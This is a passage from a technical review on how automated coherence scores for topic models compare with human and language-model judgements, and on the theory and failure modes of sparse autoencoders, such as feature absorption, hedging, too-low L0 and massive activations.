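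A developer can't work out from a correlation of 0.4 how often a score will mislead. To estimate this, Hoyle and colleagues pooled the 150 topics from each collection, drew two random sets of fifty and treated them as the output of two models. They did this 1,000 times and looked at the cases where a score showed a statistically significant difference between the sets. People's judgements showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of those cases for NPMI and 19% to 45% for C_V.

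Jargon explains part of the discrepancy. Workers reported how familiar they were with the words, and topics with a higher NPMI or C_V tended to contain less familiar ones (a correlation of −0.29). They knew the words more than 90% of the time for latent Dirichlet allocation and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70% of the time for the Dirichlet-VAE. The topics with the largest disagreements show the pattern clearly:

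| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers, amidships | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The abbreviations in the top row come from company earnings reports, where they nearly always appear together, much like the invented pair with an NPMI of 1. "City" and "mayor" are just as closely related, but each also appears in many passages without the other.

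As with the real estate listings, a specialist might find the earnings topic clear. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of workers who didn't know the words, the Dirichlet-VAE's human scores rose substantially. But NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models, so unfamiliar words can't be the whole explanation.

### Topics that experts could not label

If ignorance of the subject were the main problem, coherence scores should do better with specialists. A study by Doogan and Buntine offers a test. Four experts labeled topics that latent Dirichlet allocation and MetaLDA, a newer model designed for short texts, had produced from Australian political tweets. Each expert supplied 780 labels, writing "NA" if no label came to mind.

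No coherence score correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic, or with how closely their labels agreed. One topic, "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", ranked ninth of sixty by NPMI, but the experts couldn't label it. Colours often occur together, so a score based on pairs of words would rate most of these pairs highly, even though the list as a whole has no subject.

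Doogan and Buntine calculated their scores with Palmetto in 2021, when it still squared the values in C_V, so the failure of that score is unsurprising. The squaring can't explain why NPMI also failed. They found a strong correlation between one version of NPMI, which used counts from Australian news articles, and how well a topic's label matched the tweets assigned to it, but only in the best quarter of topics from one model. In the bottom 15% of topics, the same version had an equally strong correlation in the wrong direction with how easy the tweets were to label. With so many small subsets to test, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

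The scores were also little help in choosing a model. Average NPMI was highest at 60 topics with counts from Wikipedia, but at 10 with counts from Australian news. Latent Dirichlet allocation scored highest when NPMI was averaged over all topics, while MetaLDA scored highest when it was averaged over only the best fifth or half. The choice of model therefore depended on details that papers often leave out.

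Another weakness of all these scores is that they use only a topic's top words. One of Doogan and Buntine's topics had the words "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control", and the experts sensibly labelled it "Gun control". But the tweets the model had assigned to it were about a law against foreign interference, so someone who relied on the words would have misjudged what people were discussing.

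Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021), in *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, examined whether models find the subjects analysts care about. They took lists of useful topics from two earlier studies, one of American political news and one of texts about microorganisms, and measured what share of each list a model recovered. The best models recovered 64% of the news topics and 44% of the biological ones. This share had no strong and consistent correlation with coherence. A model is unlikely to score well on coverage if its topics are nonsense, but all its topics can be coherent and still miss half of what the analyst was looking for.

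Models with few topics recovered only the large, frequent subjects, while models with more topics found subjects of all sizes. This gives some support to the objection that the 2009 experiment undervalued finer topics.

### Stability and agreement with human categories

One response to these problems is to evaluate topic models by what people use them for, rather than by whether a topic's words look good together. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) looked at fifty randomly chosen studies from outside computer science that used topic models on text. In 94% of them, the researchers used the model to discover categories for people to interpret. Social scientists have long done this by hand in content analysis, where they read a sample of documents, agree on a set of categories and assign documents to them. Hoyle and colleagues applied two of the established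 quality checks for content analysis to topic models.

The stability check tests whether the same analyst would produce the same categories again. Hoyle and colleagues ran one classical and four neural models ten times each, with different settings, on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills from the US Congress. They matched the topics from each pair of runs and measured the distance between their ranked words, where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap. The average distance was 0.22 to 0.41 for latent Dirichlet allocation, the classical model, and 0.38 to 0.84 for the neural models. In one example, every run of latent Dirichlet allocation produced a weather topic with words such as "storm", "tropical" and "hurricane". The Dirichlet-VAE, one of the neural models, produced "tropical, mph, storm, hurricane" in one run and "dvorak, southwestward, depressions, dissipation" in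 another.

The agreement check compares the model's grouping of documents with human categories, as if comparing the work of two analysts. The Wikipedia articles came with 279 such categories and the bills with 114. One of the measures, the adjusted Rand index, is based on whether the model and humans agree on putting each pair of documents together or apart. It is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With fifty topics, latent Dirichlet allocation scored 0.34 on the bills, while the neural models scored 0.16 to 0.26. Its advantage on Wikipedia was slight, 0.32 against 0.26 to 0.31.

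Hoyle and colleagues compared how topic models distributed documents over topics and found that the Dirichlet-VAE, which had easily won on NPMI in 2021, was the least stable model in nearly every setting. Its agreement with human categories was middling to good, but mostly lower than that of latent Dirichlet allocation, a much older method. Choosing good fixed settings in advance helped the neural models, but latent Dirichlet allocation still did better in most comparisons.

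Stability is only a form of reliability, so a model that produced the same useless topics every time would be perfectly stable. Korenčić and colleagues found no correlation between stability and the share of useful topics that a model recovered. Agreement with human categories comes closer to measuring validity, but it requires documents that people have already sorted, which an analyst with a new collection usually lacks.

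### The case for keeping the scores

Lim and Lauw, who diagnosed the defect in C_V, nevertheless defend coherence scores. They suspected that earlier studies had reached conflicting results because each had used a few hundred topics from particular models and texts. So they drew lists of ten words directly from word counts, without a topic model, and gave 100 lists to each of eight groups of five people. The participants sorted the words in each list into clusters of words that belonged together. A list counted as more coherent if they put more pairs of its words in the same cluster.

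These are the average correlations between that measure and the automated scores, with word counts from Wikipedia, from medical articles (PubMed) and from abstracts in other sciences (arXiv):

| Score | Wikipedia | PubMed | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| NPMI without the constant | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| C_V, corrected | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| UMass | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

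With counts from Wikipedia, every score except UMass did clearly better than in Hoyle and colleagues' 2021 experiment. Counts from the scientific texts worked less well, even though most participants had a background in science. Lim and Lauw conclude that the scores are still meaningful. They recommend Wikipedia counts for matching human judgement, but are also confident in using the scientific texts for more specialized purposes.

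Lim and Lauw's design probably accounts for much of the improvement. Their lists ranged from closely related words to random ones, whereas Hoyle and colleagues had compared tuned models whose topics were mostly decent. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, just as height predicts basketball skill much better in the general population than among professional players. Lim and Lauw also used only the 20,000 most frequent English words, which excluded most of the jargon that had distorted NPMI scores before. And they used NPMI to construct most of the lists, so the lists differed strongly in the score being tested.

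If so, the two results are compatible. A coherence score can probably separate sensible topics from junk, at least when the words are ordinary English. It is much less able to show which of two well-tuned models is better, though papers on new models mostly use it for that comparison. NPMI seems reasonable for an analyst who wants to discard the worst ten topics out of a hundred before reading the rest.

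Even this modest use needs care outside general English text. Prouteau and colleagues note that studies of human agreement have mostly used news and Wikipedia, which leaves specialized collections largely untested. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) tested a coherence score for topics that change over time against the judgements of three annotators. Agreement varied greatly between models and collections, and for one model of scientific papers the correlation was 0.007. Each combination of model and collection had only 20 topics, so that result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.45. It is a reason for caution but does not refute the score.

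### Language models as judges

Large language models are the newest substitute for human judges. In 2023, Stammbach and colleagues gave them the word intrusion and rating tasks that people had done, and Rahimi and colleagues did something similar in 2024. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' agreement with people was mixed and that the older coherence scores sometimes did better. These tests also share the weakness that let the gun control topic pass, because the language model is given only the top words.

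Researchers have begun to check the older scores against such judgements. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compared the two on 90 fitted models for each of three collections. NPMI's correlation with a language model's coherence ratings was 0.55 on one collection, 0.23 on another and −0.34 on the third, labelled "LEGAL". The correlation for C_V, evidently still in use, varied similarly. For UMass, it was between 0.57 and 0.65 on all three.

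This is almost the reverse of Lim and Lauw's result with people, where UMass did worst. This may be because the 90 models differ in how fine their topics are. UMass scores common words higher, and coarse topics contain more of them, so UMass would do well here if the language model also rated coarse topics higher. These correlations are between two automated scores, so they can't show which is closer to human judgement.

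In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle and colleagues changed the task to resemble what an analyst does with a topic model. A person reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from one topic and writes a label for the category. They then rate how well each of seven more documents fits the label, on a scale from one to five, and rank those documents. A topic does well if these judgements agree with the model's estimate of how strongly each document belongs to the topic. The gun control topic would do badly, because the documents wouldn't fit the label that its words suggest.

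The team applied this test to latent Dirichlet allocation and two newer methods, using eight topics per model from Wikipedia articles and eight from congressional bills. A version of latent Dirichlet allocation about 20 years old did best with human participants. The Contextualized Topic Model, which uses a pretrained language model, came second, and BERTopic, which groups documents by similarity of meaning, came last.

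They then ranked the topics by the human results and by NPMI, and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For NPMI, τ on Wikipedia was −0.15 for the rating task and −0.18 for the ranking task, and on the bills it was practically zero. To see how much agreement to expect, they also compared each annotator with the others, which gave 0.41 and 0.34 on Wikipedia but only 0.09 and 0.18 on the bills. On Wikipedia, then, annotators agreed somewhat with each other, but NPMI did not agree with them. On the bills, people agreed so little about which topics were better that no score could have matched their judgments well.

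Language models did better than NPMI when they carried out the same steps. On Wikipedia, the best of them, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 0.48 on the rating task, slightly above the level of a single annotator. On the bills it scored 0.22. When judging individual documents, the larger models were at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator 52% to 71% of the time. The models tested all date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may well do better.

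Hoyle and colleagues' language model replaces only one annotator, so it can't reveal when several people would put the same topic in different categories, which is a strong sign that the topic is poor. Their annotators were also crowdworkers with no research question of their own, so the test can't yet show whether a language model would agree with a specialist about which topics are worth having.

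## How far a sparse autoencoder resembles a topic model

Findings from topic modelling apply to SAEs only as far as the two methods are alike. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the SAE training objective from a topic model, which makes the comparison much more exact. But the derivation covers only the objective, and interpretability researchers want latents to describe what a network computes, which nobody expects of topics.

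### A topic model that produces embeddings

Latent Dirichlet allocation generates words, whereas an SAE reconstructs lists of numbers. Girrbach and Akata therefore define a continuous topic model, which generates embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a whole document or image. (The continuous topic model has the same initials as the correlated topic model of the 2009 experiment, but it is a different model.)

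The model builds an embedding much as latent Dirichlet allocation writes a document:

1. Draw a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% arts and 30% budgets.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which corresponds to the number of words.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic at random according to the mixture. Then draw a direction close to that topic's own direction, and a strength.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add everything up and add some random noise.

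On average, a document's embedding is a weighted sum of topic directions, just as the expected word counts in latent Dirichlet allocation are a weighted sum of the topics' word distributions. The embedding of a document about the arts therefore lies mostly in the arts direction.

### From three assumptions to the SAE objective

To get from this model to an SAE, Girrbach and Akata assume that:

- each embedding is the sum of a very large number of very small contributions
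- all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction
- given the document's mixture, the total strength of each topic is independent of the others.

Because contributions from one topic share a direction, they can be added together. The embedding x then becomes

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + noise

where each d is a topic's direction and each f is its total strength. Apart from the fixed offset, this is the decomposition that an SAE uses.

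The next step runs the model backwards and asks which strengths are most probable for a given embedding. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how probable the strengths were beforehand (the prior) times how probable the embedding is if the strengths are right. The noise follows a normal distribution, so the second part depends only on the squared error. For the prior, Girrbach and Akata choose a distribution that falls exponentially as the total strength grows and treats all mixtures of topics as equally likely. Taking the negative logarithm gives

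‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + β(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) + constant

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets how fast the prior falls. The most probable strengths are those that make this quantity smallest. Multiplying it by 2σ² gives the SAE's training objective, with a penalty weight λ of 2σ²β. A researcher who raises λ is in effect assuming that the data are noisier or that topics are usually weaker.

In the earlier example with the activation (3, 4), both reconstructions were exact, so only the prior distinguishes them. Their total strengths were 7 and 5, so if β is 1, the second is e² times as probable as the first, or about seven times.

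The argument is a little loose because it makes two different assumptions about κ, the typical total strength. One step requires κ to be large, so that a document's actual contributions closely match its topic mixture, but the penalty takes the simple form above only if κ is 1. This mismatch weakens the link to the word-by-word process of latent Dirichlet allocation, though the final objective still follows from the simplified model with one total strength per topic.

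TopK SAEs have no penalty on strength, so they need a different argument. An exact calculation would require comparing every possible set of active topics, which is impractical. Girrbach and Akata treat the encoder's choice of k latents as an approximation to that calculation, where the researcher sets k.

### What the derivation leaves open

The same objective follows from a model without topics. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives it from sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed to describe how brains might represent images. Any model in which data are sparse weighted sums plus normally distributed noise can lead to much the same objective. Deriving the objective from a topic model therefore shows that one can read an SAE as a topic model, but it gives no reason to prefer that reading.

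Lubana and colleagues point out that an SAE's penalty, because it is a sum over tokens, implicitly assumes that the latents on one token are independent of those on the next. In the language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The activations also became more complex further into a text, while the SAE objective assumes that about the same number of latents is enough throughout.

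Girrbach and Akata work with embeddings of whole documents. The topic model reading is more plausible for these than for the token activations that most interpretability research studies, because separate documents are often close to independent, while neighbouring tokens clearly aren't.

The assumption has practical effects in image models too. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the assumption that neighbouring patches of an image tend to share concepts. On synthetic data with known concepts, their SAEs recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On a real image model, the latents matched labelled concepts better, but reconstruction got worse.

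The derivation also takes the topic directions as given and covers only how to estimate their strengths. It doesn't show that training will find the right directions, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that accurate reconstruction alone can't show this either. Even with the right dictionary, a trained SAE may miss the most probable strengths because, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests, its encoder may be too simple to learn the usual solutions.

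Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are thematic components rather than directions for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept by changing its activations. They recommend using SAEs to discover unknown themes, as does *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). That may be good advice, but the conclusion about steering doesn't follow from their derivation, which doesn't cover how a network responds when someone changes an activation. That conclusion needs experimental evidence, which is mixed. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that steering worked two to three times as well once they left out latents with little effect on the output.

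### Readable latents and accurate ones

A topic is meant to help someone understand a collection of documents. If readers who know the subject can't make sense of a topic, it has largely failed, so a well-designed human test comes close to measuring the goal itself. A latent is also supposed to correspond to something in the network, which people can't check by reading examples.

Arad and colleagues describe a latent that is easy to interpret but misleading. It fires on the word "primary", and that label correctly describes its input. But strengthening the latent made the model hardly any more likely to write "primary". At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Another latent strongly promoted "hair" in the output, although the words that activated it most were not about hair. Among thousands of latents sampled from two Gemma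 2 models, few scored highly both for matching the input and for affecting the output as expected.

A latent can also be accurate but hard to read. Many SAEs have latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and researchers often suspect these are accidents of training. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions these latents cover from the activations and trained new SAEs on the rest. Few such latents reappeared, which suggests the originals reflected something in the network. Some of them track a token's position in the text, and others help regulate how uncertain the model's predictions are. A person looking at the words that activate such a latent would probably see nothing the words have in common and give the latent a poor score.

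The main negative result from topic modelling, that a good fit doesn't guarantee interpretability, carries over well to sparse autoencoders. Specific numbers, such as NPMI's correlations with human ratings, don't carry over, because they depend on the word lists and the models that produced them. Human judgement is also a less decisive test of a latent than of a topic. A bad rating is a serious problem for a topic, but a latent with a bad rating may still describe the network accurately, and one with a good rating may not.

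### SAE-TM: latents as topics

Girrbach and Akata turned their theory into a topic model, SAE-TM. They train an SAE on document embeddings, estimate which words go with each latent, and merge latents whose words are similar until they have the number of topics they want. Changing that number doesn't require retraining the SAE.

One study compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on five text collections. Phi-4, a language model, tried to pick out a word that didn't belong among each topic's words, and rated each topic's coherence from 0 to 100. With 50 topics, it found the intruding word 54% of the time for SAE-TM and 45% for the best rival, where guessing would give 17%. The coherence ratings were 77 for SAE-TM and 70 for the best rival. SAE-TM's lead was about as large with 500 topics. It also had the highest average coherence on three image collections.

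The averages hide some variation. On restaurant reviews, a rival called CombinedTM did better on word intrusion in four of the five settings for the number of topics, but on tweets it did no better than guessing, which pulled its average down. The comparison also leaves out latent Dirichlet allocation, which had matched or beaten neural models in several of the human evaluations.

Coherence is only part of what makes a topic useful, as the dispute over automated scores showed. Girrbach and Akata therefore also asked Phi-4 whether topics were relevant to the documents they had been assigned to. Phi-4 judged SAE-TM's topics relevant only 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the best rival method. Girrbach and Akata explain that the assigned topics are often broad, which makes their relevance harder to recognize. They also acknowledge that a latent's strength doesn't always match the importance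 of its topic, although they use it to estimate that importance in their derivation.

They present these results as confirmation of their theory. The results show that SAEs can be useful for finding topics. But we would also expect some readable latents if SAEs were doing sparse coding, so good topics can't establish which account of SAEs is right.

### Mechanistic Topic Models: latents as words

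In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) introduce Mechanistic Topic Models, which keep the existing topic models but replace words with latents. They run a document through Gemma 2 9B, count how many tokens strongly activate each latent, and give these counts to a topic model in place of word counts. Each latent therefore corresponds to a word, rather than to a topic as in Girrbach and Akata's work.

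Before fitting a model, Zheng and colleagues remove latents whose descriptions concern programming, mathematics, grammar, formatting or very common words. They also remove latents that fire on more than 1% of the SAE's training data or appear in nearly every document. This leaves about 8,750 of the SAE's roughly 16,000 latents. They call this step crucial because their models do poorly without it. Explaining how Gemma works, however, would require many of the discarded latents, since a language model has to handle grammar and formatting to predict text. The best dictionary for topics is therefore unlikely to be the best description of the network.

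In topic models that use latents, a topic is a list of short descriptions rather than words. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, ordinary latent Dirichlet allocation found a religious topic and two broad poetic ones. The version with latents also found a religious topic, along with one on race and cultural identity and another on history and civic life.

NPMI can't fairly compare models with such different vocabularies, so Zheng and colleagues developed a test called topic judge. GPT-4.1 reads a document and the topics two models assigned to it, then chooses the set that better captures the document. The researchers convert these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead over another would be expected to win about 64% of the time.

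Zheng and colleagues tested eight collections, showing the judge either each topic's top entries or a one-sentence summary. A Mechanistic Topic Model came first in 14 of the 16 comparisons. In 42 of 48 direct pairings, the latent-based version of a model beat the word-based version. The advantage was largest for short comments, poems and stories. The main exception was congressional bills, where all three word-based models won when the judge saw the top entries, apparently because precise legal keywords were more informative than vague descriptions of latents.

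The coherence results were less clear. GPT-4.1 rated the word-based BERTopic highest on Wikipedia articles, at 2.97 out of 3, while the Mechanistic Topic Models scored just under 2.8. On poems, the best Mechanistic Topic Model scored 2.61 and the best word-based model 2.36.

To check GPT-4.1's ratings, Zheng and colleagues asked 68 people to rank topics for Wikipedia articles and poems. The rank correlations between the human and model ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. These results are encouraging, but each correlation covers only eight models, much like the early results for NPMI.

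The human ratings also suggest that part of the advantage of latents over words comes from how the topics are presented. When people saw the top entries for Wikipedia articles, latent Dirichlet allocation had a rating of 1,529 with words and 1,657 with latents. When they saw summaries, both versions scored 1,574, although GPT-4.1 still preferred the one with latents by 77 points. The two versions were also almost level on summaries of the poem topics. People may find a list of phrases more informative than a list of words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Embedded Topic Model was still rated clearly higher with latents when people saw summaries.

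## Theory and synthetic data: why a good reconstruction can miss the features

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check directly whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found them. They can work out mathematically when it should find them, and train SAEs on synthetic activations whose features they chose. Both approaches show that an SAE can score well on reconstruction while merging features or missing most of them.

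### The case for reconstruction

A dictionary cannot explain what it fails to reconstruct. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, the network may be using that 30% for something important, and studying the latents will not reveal it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize a stronger argument in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K feature directions, drawn from a much larger set. They prove that if the features occur in all combinations, no other dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A smaller dictionary could do so only by sometimes using at least twice as many entries at once.

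Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the network has features, so a second theorem covers that case. Suppose an SAE has the right number of active latents and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Then it must recover the most common features, and larger SAEs also recover progressively rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. If their vocabulary is very small, one word for the pair might be useful. But describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk". If trees and sidewalks often appear apart, having a separate word for each makes descriptions shorter on average.

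To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings from two large models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%. These results are encouraging because earlier work had found SAEs to be unstable. But a direction that many SAEs share isn't necessarily a true feature, since SAEs with the same objective can make the same mistakes.

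*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* lists four conditions under which separate training runs should arrive at nearly the same dictionary and latent strengths. The SAE must have low reconstruction error and enough data, latents that fire together must point in clearly different directions, and they must occur in varied combinations. The paper also proves that low error alone is not enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while choosing different latents.

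### Absorption

Language often violates the condition that features occur in varied combinations. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without a feature for "starts with S".

Let p be the general feature and c the specific one, which occurs only together with p. Both directions have length one and they are at right angles. When both features are present at strength 1, the activation is p + c. An SAE can reconstruct it with a separate latent for each feature, or with one merged latent that points along p + c:

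| Latents used for p + c | Squared error | Active latents | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for p and one for c | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The SAE can still use a separate latent for p when p occurs alone, so the error stays at zero on all inputs. If p occurs on 25% of inputs and c on 5%, merging lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. The merged latent therefore scores better on the training objective, even though the network has two separate features.

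In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with four latents on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. They call this absorption because the specific feature's latent has absorbed the general feature.

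Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a different latent fires instead. The "starts with S" component of this second latent's direction is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but this latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Once they had taken out the S component, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

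The text examples on which the main latent fires show only words starting with S, with no sign that "short" is missing. Explained variance doesn't reveal the gap either, because merging doesn't make reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and their measure probably underestimates it. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents, which usually reconstruct better, so a better score can come with more absorption.

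The sparsity penalty can also make the specific features disappear. *HiPACE* (2026) considers several specific features that share a general direction, where each adds a small component of its own, of size α. Suppose k of them are present at once and the penalty is λ for each active latent. With one latent per feature, the error is zero and the penalty is λk. A single latent for the general direction has a penalty of only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper if

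α² < λ(k − 1)/k

When k = 4, λ = 0.1 and α² = 0.07, the single latent has a total loss of 0.38, compared with 0.40 for the four separate ones. It reproduces 98% of the activation's squared length but captures none of the differences between the specific features.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Their theory predicts that general features lost in this way will return in large enough SAEs, and they found some examples. As they increased the size of the SAE, the best latent for the prefix "a" got worse, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. This fits the arithmetic above, because saving an active latent helps little when an SAE already has enough of them. However, they studied embeddings of whole texts, so it isn't clear that larger SAEs would also fix absorption in the single-token activations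 that Chanin and colleagues studied.

### Hedging

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and requires enough latents for both features. When an SAE has too few latents, minimizing squared error can itself lead it to mix features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with a single-latent SAE.

In one example, feature p occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with c on another 10%. The ideal latent would point along p and ignore c. Its squared error would be 0 when p occurs alone and 1 when c is also present, or 0.10 on average over all inputs. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees from p towards c raises the error to 0.08 when p is alone but lowers it to 0.45 when both are present, so the average drops to 0.07. The latent with the lowest average error therefore matches neither feature.

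This is called hedging. Absorption requires that one feature always accompany another, but hedging can occur with a weaker correlation. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between some positively correlated features, but it doesn't help when c occurs only with p or when the correlation is negative.

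To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the added training should remove those parts from them. They therefore measured how far the old latents shifted along the new latents' directions and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. The remaining shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the SAEs got wider but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

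Changing the size of an SAE may therefore just replace one problem with the other. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, are trained so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This reduces absorption, but the smallest groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in them.

### Setting L0 too low

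An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still mix features together if it can use only a few latents at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created synthetic data with 50 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 features present on each input. The features were all at right angles to one another, which should make this an easy case, and an SAE with an L0 of 11 did learn every feature correctly.

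They then trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one they had built by hand from the true features, also with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the one with the correct features had 4.88. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed several features. With only five active latents to represent about eleven features, a latent reduces the error on average if it includes a little of the features that tend to occur with its own.

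Better training would not solve this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can always reduce the error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

At any L0 below the true one, the correct dictionary has a higher error than a trained SAE with mixed latents. On the usual plot of error against sparsity, a new method that found exactly the right features would therefore look worse than existing SAEs.

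An L0 that is too high also leads to mixing, although many latents stay correct. To find the right L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average similarity between pairs of latents, since latents that contain parts of the same features resemble each other. On the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also roughly where sparse probing worked best. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they would be too sparse by this standard.

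The value of 200 is much less certain than the synthetic result. In *A is for Absorption*, the latents for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. There may be no single correct value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

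### Rare features

Squared error is an average over inputs, so a feature counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A feature that occurs on a tenth of tokens counts about a thousand times as much as an equally strong one that occurs on one token in 10,000.

Suppose a network has 100 common features, each present on 10% of tokens, and 10,000 rare ones, each present on 0.01%. All have the same strength, occur independently and don't overlap. The common features then account for 9 units of variance and the rare ones for 1. A dictionary with only the common features has an explained variance of 0.90 but contains just 1% of the features.

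Peng and colleagues' theorem has a similar limitation. For an SAE with m latents, it guarantees recovery only of features that are common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as frequent as the first. The guarantee for an SAE with 10,000 latents then covers only roughly the 100 most common features, up to a constant factor. Their SAEs did much better than this in simulations.

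Favouring common features is reasonable for describing typical text. It is less suitable for finding rarer things such as signs of deception, which may appear in only a tiny share of the data. The SAE could miss such a feature completely with no visible effect on the score.

### Massive activations

Squared error also depends on size, so one very large component can hide other errors, as the dominant direction did in Qwen-2.5-7B. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

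unexplained share outside the direction ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

If one direction holds a share w = 0.95 of the variance, an SAE that captures it fully but misses half of the remaining variance still has an explained variance of 97.5%. The unexplained share outside that direction is 50%, which is 20 times the reported 2.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found a factor of about 890.

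The enormous values behind the dominant direction, known as massive activations, often stay about the same when the text changes. The model seems to use them to control attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Delisle and Tan studied ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from a middle layer, with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions. For most models they repeated the training from five random starting points. GPT-2 was one of five models in which only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents (those whose removal does the most damage) had a close match in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. One would expect the opposite, since the latents that matter most to the model should be the easiest to find again.

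Suppose two latents lean away from the dominant direction by the same angle, on opposite sides. When both fire equally, their sideways parts cancel and the sum points exactly along the dominant direction. Infinitely many such pairs give zero error, and the TopK objective has the same value for all of them.

These latents look important because removing one upsets the cancellation. If two of them each have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the dominant direction, removing one leaves a squared error four times as large as removing both. To check this in real SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole latent.

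They also added a small penalty on the strength of the latents in GPT-2. Leaning latents need a larger total strength to produce the same sum, so the penalty favors a single latent along the dominant direction. The share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Reconstruction therefore hardly distinguished SAEs whose most important latents were reproducible from those whose most important latents were not.

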